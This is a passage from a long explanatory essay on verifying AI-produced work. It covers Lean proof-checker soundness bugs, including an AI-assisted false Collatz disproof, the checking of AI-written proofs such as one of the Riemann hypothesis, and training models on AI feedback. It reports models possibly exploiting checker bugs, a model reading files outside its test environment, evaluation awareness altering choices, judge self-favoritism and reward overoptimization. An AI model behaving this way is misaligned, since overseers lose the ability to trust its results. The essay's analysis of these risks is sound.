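Lean had a similar problem in July. Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a kernel bug that Lean's developers fixed on July 22. The risk was limited because, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks already worked. The bug did not endanger people who used comparator.

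Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

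The disproof was false, and it passed only because of two unrelated bugs. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) what each program had failed to check. A kernel must confirm that every part of a definition has the right type, so that nobody can put a list where a number belongs. Lean's kernel skipped this check for some parts of one complicated kind of data type. Nanoda checked those parts, but it failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. The disproof contained an expression that old versions of nanoda wrongly accepted, hidden in a part that Lean's kernel did not check.

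On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week earlier. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of the nanoda bug. Anyone who relies on two checkers needs current versions of both, since attackers can learn from a published fix what to try on people who haven't updated.

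Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. The search led to six fixes in early August, and later work with OpenAI's internal models found three more ways to prove a falsehood. Many of the summer's bugs worked only inside a running copy of Lean. By the account in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), five could mislead someone who rechecked a stranger's proof with the official kernel alone:

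| What went wrong in the official kernel or its runtime | Did nanoda have the same bug? |
|---|---|
| It did not check some parts of a complicated data type (the Collatz bug) | No, but the disproof used a second bug in nanoda |
| It failed to recognize some types that might be propositions | No |
| The result of one comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | No |
| One test returned "no" for an expression it could not classify, instead of rejecting it | Yes |
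| A memory counter could overflow on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory | No |

None of this shows that AI models cheat in this way unprompted. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions. But training rewards a model for whatever passes the check, and models can evidently find such bugs, so it would be unwise to rely on models not to exploit them.

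### Whether a second checker is worth having

Lawrence Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who created the proof assistant Isabelle, took the Collatz case as evidence against storing proofs. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, an independent checker accepted the error too. Paulson compared stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere, only to find after a breakdown that the spare doesn't start either.

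Paulson also argued that the burden and the breakdown have the same cause. Systems that store proofs tend to put complicated features into the kernel, including the data types behind the Collatz bug. Isabelle and its relatives start from a few simple axioms and derive such features from them outside the kernel, so a mistake in the derivation cannot produce a false theorem. Deriving the features takes a lot of tedious work. He conceded that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommended HOL Light or HOL4, two related systems, to people whose main concern is soundness.

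De Moura's postmortem appeared two days later and did not mention Paulson, but it contains a reply to him. The false disproof had to exploit two different bugs, so the second checker at least made the attack harder. Nanoda also caught all the errors that Selsam's first search found in the official kernel.

That first search is weaker evidence than it sounds. As far as anyone knows, two of its six fixes did not concern soundness, and only one closed a hole that a false proof could still exploit after being exported and rechecked. The later bugs are mixed evidence. Nanoda rejected both exploits of the comparison bug, but it accepted the false proof that relied on the faulty test. Both programs had made that mistake, so an attacker needed only the one to fool them both.

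Still, the table favors de Moura on the practical question. An up-to-date nanoda shared only one of the five bugs with the official kernel. Another checker, Lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design, but its developers believe it did not have the bug found in nanoda. If they are right, no bug in the table would have affected all three programs. Paulson was right that independent checkers had no record of catching such errors before July. They now have one, but only for bugs that people were deliberately looking for.

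Two proof checkers can share mistakes, as AI judges do, but people can find the cause, such as a copied algorithm, in the source code. They can then write a third checker that does that part differently.

The two designs also protect against different things. A small kernel leaves less room for mistakes, while a stored proof lets someone recheck a stranger's work on a clean machine. A system can have both, and supporters of each design have moved toward the other. When Makarius and Paulson discussed on Isabelle's mailing list how to increase confidence in its proofs, Makarius, one of Isabelle's main developers, wanted an independently written and maintained checker. Paulson stressed proofs that a mathematician can read, as a complement to such tools.

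In August, Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, released a tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated data types from a few basic ones. This approach is close to what Paulson recommends, and the tool caught both exploits of the comparison bug.

### Checkers with their own proofs of correctness

Searching for bugs can't show that none remain, but a proof about the checker itself could rule out a whole class of them. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) took a large step toward such a proof. It presents the first complete checker for the current version of Lean apart from the official one, written in Lean so that people could prove theorems about it. The checker was 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel but could check all of Mathlib. By August 2026 the proof did not yet cover the data types involved in the Collatz bug. De Moura says that finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

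Breitner did not want to wait, so he first tried a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. This would have shown that each accepted proof was good without showing that the checker was correct in general. The checker worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow.

His next attempt, con-leche, became part of Lean in October. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof of its consistency, under "heavy supervision" by Breitner. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people used con-leche, among other tools, to check it.

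The consistency proof translates Lean into set theory. Each type becomes a set, and each expression of that type becomes a member of the set. Lean treats a proposition as a type whose members are its proofs, so a false proposition such as 0 = 1 becomes the empty set. The theorem is that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, the whole collection can be translated this way. If con-leche accepted a proof of 0 = 1, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

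This rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, including the first four kinds in the table. It does not rule out the fifth, the memory counter bug, because con-leche is a Lean program and depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. A bug in Lean's runtime might make con-leche accept an invalid proof, but Rust's runtime is unlikely to have the same bug.

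Running both checkers also partly answers Thompson. An attacker would have to corrupt two compilers so that the resulting programs accepted the same false proof. But the Lean and Rust compilers usually rely on the same toolkit, LLVM, to produce the final machine code, and the two checkers may run on the same processor.

The Lean Kernel Arena publicly tests proof checkers. In late November it listed 36, including ones written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX, which suggests that writing a checker is manageable. The arena ran them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine checkers accepted between one and six of the invalid proofs, and the other 27, including con-leche and con-ron, accepted none. Con-leche declined to judge three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones, so it cannot yet handle everything that Lean allows. Because the test files are public and authors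 can fix their checkers until they pass, a perfect score is only weak evidence that a checker has no undiscovered bugs.

### Whether the proof of a proof checker is circular

The official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. But people wanted con-leche because they had found bugs in the official kernel. This looks similar to the company relying on its second AI model to check its first.

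The reasoning would be completely circular if the official kernel were the only reason to believe the proof. For the kernel to accept a false proof, either a mistake in the proof would have to trigger an unknown kernel bug by chance, or Claude would have to have exploited one on purpose without Breitner noticing. Both are possible but unlikely, and other checkers can test for them. The arena includes a file exported from the con-leche project. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted it, including nanoda, while most of the others declined it or ran out of time. If the file contains the consistency proof, as its size suggests, many programs besides the official kernel have checked the proof. Con-leche also accepted the file, but that is almost no additional evidence, since a broken checker might approve a false proof of its own correctness.

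Logic sets a deeper limit that no amount of programming can remove. Kurt Gödel proved in his second incompleteness theorem that a consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Such a proof would give us little reason to trust the system anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent.

Con-leche's proof avoids the contradiction with Gödel by assuming that the set theory used in the translation is consistent, and showing that con-leche is then consistent too. This assumption goes slightly beyond the usual axioms of mathematics. Hales describes a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who translated ordinary set theory into a logic like Lean's, and a version of that logic back into set theory. The translation back needs extra axioms stating that certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals,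 exist.

Nobody can prove from ordinary set theory that these sets exist. The evidence that the combined axioms are consistent is that mathematicians have studied them for decades and looked for contradictions without finding any. People have to judge how strong that evidence is. But a company that checks its dose calculator this way does not have to judge the axioms again for each proof, and it relies on much the same assumption as the rest of modern mathematics.

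### Why it helps that anyone can attack the checker

Disputes about kernel bugs are unusually easy to settle. Someone who finds a bug can publish a proof that 0 = 1, and anyone can run the checker and see it accept the proof. Nobody has to weigh the finder's credentials or ask a panel whether the mistake is real. The developers can then fix the bug and add the false proof to a public test suite, so that every later checker has to reject it.

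They can also recheck old work. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, so after fixing a bug, people can quickly find out whether any theorem in the library depended on it. If the medical company learned that its physicians had all overlooked the same drug interaction, they would have to reread the replies at five minutes each.

Rechecking is harder for the largest AI-written proofs. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is over 13 million lines long, another project exceeds 50 million, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines. The current way of running independent checkers does not scale to such sizes, according to De Moura, so the people who most need a second checker may have to do without one for now.

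The method also works only for claims that people can state formally. The medical company can write "the dose never exceeds the maximum for the patient's weight" in Lean, but a checked proof does not show that the company wrote down the right maximum. Nobody knows how to write "this is good advice about chest pain" in Lean, so for most of the 10,000 replies the chain of checks still has to end somewhere else.

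## What people must still read when a proof has been checked

A checker can determine whether the company's proof about its dose calculator proves the formal statement, but not whether that statement matches what people meant.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a two-line example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might write in Lean that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ, and name this "FermatsLastTheorem". Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice the mistake at once, but a checker would not detect it because nothing in the file shows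 that the author meant positive numbers.

### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard wrote the post after OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Before believing that Lean has confirmed a theorem, he wants answers to four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
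4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Answering the first question requires someone who understands the mathematics, but answering the second may require only a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

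The third question matters because code can compile without proving what it seems to prove. In Lean, the keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. An author can also add the desired conclusion as an axiom, or import a file that changes the meaning of a word in the statement. The tool comparator guards against all of these. Someone writes the intended statement in a separate "challenge" file, and comparator confirms that the submitted theorem has the same statement and uses only permitted axioms. Comparator's page on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, lists what the guarantee assumes, such as a working sandbox around the submitted code.

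The fourth question is the reason for running several independent checkers.

### The Riemann hypothesis, step by step

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after applying Buzzard's four questions.

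Mathlib already contained a statement, so nobody had to write a new one. For every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this line. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, from a website written by an AI model, recounts how the condition about 1 was added. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there. When the mathematician David Loeffler first announced a formal statement, it lacked the condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. Without the condition, the statement would have been false if the assigned value were zero, for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value is about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference. Anyone who accepts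 this first step is trusting those mathematicians and the people who reviewed the definitions the statement uses, including that of the zeta function.

For the second step, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. One of them, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. He ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so Claude helped to check a proof it had helped to find. An agent can misreport a result, so this would be a serious weakness if his report were the only evidence. But Sutherland also published the commands and the files' hashes, fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file, so other people can repeat the checks without Claude.

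In the third step, members of the community put Mathlib's statement into a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a separate comparison program in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem has exactly this statement. Sutherland found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, which rules out a quiet change to the definition of the zeta function. Here people are trusting two comparison programs and a very short file.

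Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers accepted the exported proof. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that shipped with Lean had returned no verdict because they did not support one of the proof's data types. A newer con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes. Claude wrote con-leche and also had a part in the proof and in running Sutherland's checks. A reader uneasy about this can ignore con-leche and rely on the official kernel and nanoda, which are both older.

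The release also proves similar results for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function. Those statements were not in Mathlib, so people have to read them. Artificial Wasteland counts 19 lines for all the statements together, or 24 with the list of axioms. They need careful reading because in one of them, changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would make the statement false.

Even these lines depend on the library they use. On November 25, Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a much shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines, that uses a different version of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the main definitions were the same in both versions but some lower-level ones had changed, and he had not formally checked that the two versions were equivalent.

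### Longer statements and missing ones

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because its statement is short and Mathlib already had the definitions. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a 43-million-line Lean proof, produced by AI agents in 24 days, of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem is much harder to state. It gives a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, made up of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. To state it, someone has to define every item on the list, and Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups.

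Axiom's statement therefore depends on Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. According to Buzzard's post on Xena, the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they contain the definitions. At a minute a line, one person would need about 93 hours to read the crucial lines. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

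Buzzard found that, of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who assumed it did would have been wrong for about 13% of these papers. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later nobody had done so systematically, although Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining papers to fail.

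A Lean proof of the right theorem also doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a GPT-6 model a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model found the correct factors and returned a valid proof of the inequality.

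Bastounis and his co-authors found subtler mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one place, the paper's estimate requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and so proves something weaker. They say that the Lean code does not verify the paper's individual steps, but they do not say that the paper is wrong. Such mismatches hardly matter to someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but they matter a lot to anyone who wants to reuse one of those steps.

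### Whether a successful proof supports its statement

Buzzard remarks that by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's formal statement is that Axiom's code proves it. Many mistakes in a statement make it false, and nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. For example, nobody could have proved the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Similarly, if Axiom had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably have been missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would have been false. In a small example from *Ax-Prover* (2025), an AI prover exposed a mistranslated puzzle about prime numbers by proving its negation.

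The argument fails for mistakes that make a statement too weak. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum:

- The correct version requires the set to contain at least one point. Some point *x* then has a value at least as high as every other point's.
- Another version omits the requirement that the set contain a point. It is false for the empty set, so an attempt to prove it would fail.
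- A third reverses the order of the quantifiers, so that for every point *y* there is some point *x* with a value at least as high. This is trivially true, because *x* can be *y* itself.

A successful proof rules out the second version but not the third.

Contradictory assumptions are just as dangerous, because anything follows from them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a competition problem whose Lean version mistranslated one condition, so that no object could satisfy all the assumptions. A model could then "prove" the result without doing the mathematics. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) presents an automatic test that replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and checks whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof didn't depend on the original conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory. The case that prompted the test had already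 passed a review, because the formal statement seemed faithful when translated back into ordinary mathematics.

Axiom's definitions are unlikely to be so loose that the whole theorem is trivial, because the agents needed 43 million lines and followed the published arguments closely enough to find 34 noteworthy departures that they had to resolve. A definition that fits both the right sporadic group and some other group is harder to rule out, since the proof could succeed anyway. Axiom could reduce this risk by proving that each definition fits exactly one group and that the group has the known size. Buzzard's remark is therefore a good reason to think the statement is roughly right, but someone should still read the 5,600 lines.

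Giving that job to an AI judge would bring back the original problem. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), an automated judge accepted 97.5% of one AI translator's formal statements of competition problems, while people accepted only 62.7%. More recent models are much better at this, and people make mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people formalized and reviewed 50 theorems. Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 then found mistakes in 11 of the formal versions and missing assumptions in 7 of the original papers. People checked these findings before correcting anything. Having AI audit people's work and people check what it finds seems the best division of labor for now, though mistakes that both overlook would remain.

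### A verified program that still crashed

Software has the same gap between what people prove and what they want. An example is lean-zip, the compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. A program that left the data unchanged at both steps would also satisfy this theorem. Similarly, a calculator that always returned zero would satisfy the company's dose theorem, because it would never exceed the maximum dose.

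kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The programmer set a Claude agent to work on it, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up on code it believed to be correct. Claude used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs. In about 105 million runs it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two faults elsewhere.

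The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads the headers of archive files. The header of a 156-byte file could list several exabytes of data, and lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory and crash. Nobody had written a specification that ruled out the crash, and the agents had proved nothing about this part, so no theorem was false.

The second fault was the bug in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. When *n* was close to the largest number the computer could represent, the sum wrapped around to a tiny number, and the program wrote far more data than the reserved space could hold. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. Someone reading lean-zip's theorems more carefully could have noticed the missing specification, but not the runtime bug.

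### Who can do the reading

Reading a formal statement takes knowledge of both Lean and the subject. Mathematicians who formalize their own work already know what the theorem should mean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their papers. Mathlib also saves readers work, because people review a definition once and everyone can reuse it. According to Hales, the library has over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors.

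The medical company would probably need two people to check the statement. A pharmacist may know that a drug's maximum dose depends on kidney function but be unable to read Lean, while a Lean programmer may not know to ask about kidneys. They could go through the statement together and test it on patient cases where the pharmacist knows the right answer.

AI agents can help find mismatches. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, agents compared 26 Lean files with the website's own descriptions of them. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but the agents found and corrected thirteen descriptions that overstated what the files proved.

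Most evaluations of AI models have no formal statement for people to read. To prove that a model is honest, someone would need a formal definition of what the model believes and a way to show that its replies match those beliefs. Whether a reply is helpful depends on what the user wanted to know, and whether it is harmful depends partly on what the user does next. People can debate these questions and reach sensible judgments, but they cannot yet state them precisely enough to prove the answers.

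The company can still use formal checks for parts of a reply. *FaithSieve* (2026) does this with written mathematical proofs, splitting them into steps and checking some in Lean. It treats a successful check as strong evidence only if the Lean statement concerns the right step and expresses it faithfully. The company could check the dose arithmetic in a reply the same way, but a physician would still have to judge whether the patient should take the drug.

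## Where human judgment enters when AI feedback trains a model

The medical company can use judgments from physicians or AI models to train its model as well as grade it. Training takes far more judgments than grading, so developers have a strong reason to get them from an AI model.

### Training on human preferences

Training with AI feedback is a modified form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the model first writes two replies to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Two physicians who would give a reply different marks out of ten may still agree that it is better than another.

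The developer then trains a preference model, which reads a question and a reply and returns a score. Most preference models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If two replies have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring reply's chance is 73% with a gap of one point and 88% with a gap of two. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. The preference model can then score replies that nobody has compared.

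In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the preference model's scores serve as the reward for new replies. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the model's earlier behavior. If *β* is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(*r*/*β*),

so a weak penalty lets a small advantage in score change the model's behavior a great deal.

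A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate preference model and trains directly on the comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as simpler and often effective, though carefully tuned reinforcement learning can do better on harder tasks.

Even in RLHF, a preference model rates the replies in place of human raters during the reinforcement learning stage. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists two assumptions this requires: that raters recognize good replies, and that the preference model represents the raters faithfully.

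### Replacing the raters with written principles

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, has an AI model make the comparisons too. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted an assistant that declined harmful requests without being evasive. They wrote 16 short principles for comparing replies and called such a set a constitution.

The training had two phases. In the first, a model already trained to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticized and rewrote each reply four times, each time using a randomly chosen principle. The researchers trained a fresh model on the rewritten replies.

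In the second phase, the new model wrote two replies to each prompt, and a feedback model chose between them using a principle picked at random. One principle asked which reply a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers recorded the feedback model's probabilities instead of only its choice. If it gave option A a probability of 0.3 and option B 0.1, the label was 75% for A. They trained a preference model on these labels and then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

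When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the trained assistant's responses became extreme. The researchers fixed this by limiting the labels to between 40% and 60%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% preference implies a 4.6-point gap between two replies' scores, while a 60% preference implies a gap of only 0.4.

Crowd workers who chatted with the finished assistants judged those trained on AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human feedback. But the test favored the new method. The human feedback was collected earlier, when workers only had to choose the less harmful reply, which probably rewarded evasion. Workers in the final test were told to prefer replies that engaged with the question. The result shows that AI feedback worked, but not that an AI model judged harm better than people given the same instructions.

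### Five places where people still decide

Bai and colleagues used no human labels for harm, but human judgment still entered through the text the models first learned from, the helpfulness comparisons, the principles, the choice of feedback model and the final tests. It enters today's models in the same places, though less is public about some of them.

To apply a principle about politeness, a model must know what people call polite, which it learns from human writing. But the training data for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, also included text generated by other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). If the AI judge wrote some of that text, it may favor the model that learned from it, a problem known as preference leakage.

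The 2022 assistant learned helpfulness from 135,296 human comparisons and harmlessness from 182,831 AI comparisons, so people supplied about 43% of the comparisons. They had also written 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. For its current models, Anthropic states that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but doesn't give the number of comparisons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found nothing meaningfully new in the training summary for the next model. Outsiders therefore can't calculate what share of the preferences comes from people.

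Much more is public about the principles. In 2022 the researchers chose them in what they called a fairly ad hoc way. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution of over 35,000 tokens (Willison, 2026), or roughly 25,000 words. It describes how Claude should behave and why, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* calls it the "final authority" on the subject. Claude uses it to write training conversations and to rank possible responses. People wrote the constitution with advice from outside experts, but Anthropic also asked earlier Claude models for input, so AI judgment had some influence even on the principles.

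People choose the feedback model, and they need evidence to support that choice. Bai and colleagues tested candidates on 438 pairs of replies in which researchers had already identified the better reply. Large models that reasoned in writing performed nearly as well as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Anthropic now has Claude do the ranking, so any favoritism toward Claude models matters. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, the first model to do so since Claude Opus 4.7.

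The final tests have changed the most. In 2022, crowd workers judged more than 18,000 comparisons. For Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator ran about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand, and an AI judge scored the transcripts on several dozen traits. Experts also read hundreds of transcripts, and outside organizations ran their own tests. In this audit, people mostly decided what to test, and AI models made most of the judgments. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents, including one in which the model read files outside its test environment.

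A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently in it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test in a way that affected a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's report gives little indication of how much this changed the results, or in which direction.

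### AI feedback compared with human feedback

Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google published the best-known direct comparison of human and AI feedback in 2023. They trained the same starting model once on human comparisons and once on comparisons by PaLM 2, a Google model, and then had people judge the outputs. On summaries, people preferred the model trained on AI feedback to the starting model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human feedback 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. On a separate set of prompts, people rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model and 64% for the starting model.

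In one version, the model that gave the feedback was no larger than the model it trained, and people still preferred the trained model to its starting point 68% of the time. The gains therefore did not all depend on feedback from a stronger model. But the tasks were short, and ordinary raters could judge the results by reading them. Medical advice is harder to judge. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes that plain AI feedback sometimes made models more harmless but less correct.

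The same survey describes human feedback as noisy with little bias, and AI feedback as consistent but biased. A preference model can average out noise, but not a consistent bias. Suppose 80% of careful physicians would prefer reply A to reply B, but a fifth of the recorded choices are accidentally reversed. Then A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68% of the recorded comparisons, and the preference model still learns that A is better. If an AI judge always prefers B because it is longer, more comparisons will only reinforce that mistake. Human raters can share biases too, as when they rewarded evasive replies.

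In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda and colleagues collected both human and AI labels for about 10,000 pairs of replies. They trained preference models on different mixtures of these labels and used the results to decide which pairs people should label. Models trained on the chosen mixtures scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench than models trained on human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

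*RLTHF* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) looks for the AI's mistakes instead. An AI model labels everything, a preference model trained on those labels identifies the ones that look wrong, and people correct them. After several rounds, the method matched training on full human labels with 6% to 7% of the human work. But the preference model may miss mistakes that the AI makes consistently, because it learned from the AI's labels. The medical company should therefore also send some randomly chosen pairs to physicians, for the same reason that it spot-checks confident verdicts.

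Work in 2026 has moved toward theoretical guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human labels, and proves under what conditions the combination recovers human preferences.

### Judges trained without new human labels

Some developers have also removed human labels from the training of the judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues at Meta had one model write several replies to a prompt, score them, and train on those it scored highest and lowest. They then repeated the process with the improved model, adding no new human labels. The model's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% before the first round of self-training to 81.7% after the second.

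The model started with human conversations and rankings from a public collection, and it was tested on held-out rankings from the same collection. Its larger gain, from 9.9% to 20.4% wins against GPT-4 Turbo, came on a benchmark that GPT-4 Turbo also judged. The model's replies more than doubled in length over the same period, and AI judges often favor long replies, so the human rankings are the better evidence.

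*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), by Wang and colleagues at Meta, describes a way to train a judge model without human labels. A model answers a real user's question, then writes a similar but different question and answers that. The second answer should be a worse reply to the original question, so the researchers treat the first as the correct choice. The judge reasons about each pair, and the researchers train it on the reasoning that led to the correct choice. Over several rounds, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters improved from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench, about as high as judges trained on human labels.

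This method works much like planting errors and has the same limitation. An answer to the wrong question is easier to reject than a fluent answer to the right question that contains a natural mistake. People also created or checked many of the pairs in RewardBench, so both judges were still tested against human labels, even though they were trained without them. Using human labels only for testing is sensible because a test needs hundreds or thousands of them, while training may need hundreds of thousands.

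### Why training is harsher on a judge than measurement

A judge that is good enough to measure a model can still be dangerous to use for training it. Suppose 1% of the replies the company's model might write are bad, but the judge scores them above every good reply, perhaps because they confidently give a wrong dose. If the company only wants a pass rate, these replies make that rate wrong by about one percentage point.

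Now suppose the model writes 100 candidate replies to each question, and the company sends the patient the one with the highest score. The patient gets a good reply only if none of the 100 is one of the bad ones. The chance of a bad reply is therefore

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634, or 63%.

With 10 candidates it would be about 10%, and with 1,000 it would be almost certain. The judge's accuracy hasn't changed, but choosing the highest score selects for its worst mistakes.

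Reinforcement learning does this gradually. Suppose all good replies get the same score and the bad 1% score five points higher. With a penalty strength of 1, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of a bad reply by e⁵, or about 148, raising the share of bad replies from 1% to 60%. Doubling the penalty would keep that share to 11%, but also limit how much the model can improve where the judge is right.

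In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large preference model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They had it label comparisons, trained smaller preference models on those labels, and optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores for its outputs kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose at first and then fell, a pattern researchers call overoptimization.

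When the researchers picked the best of *n* candidates, the gain in the gold score followed

gain = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

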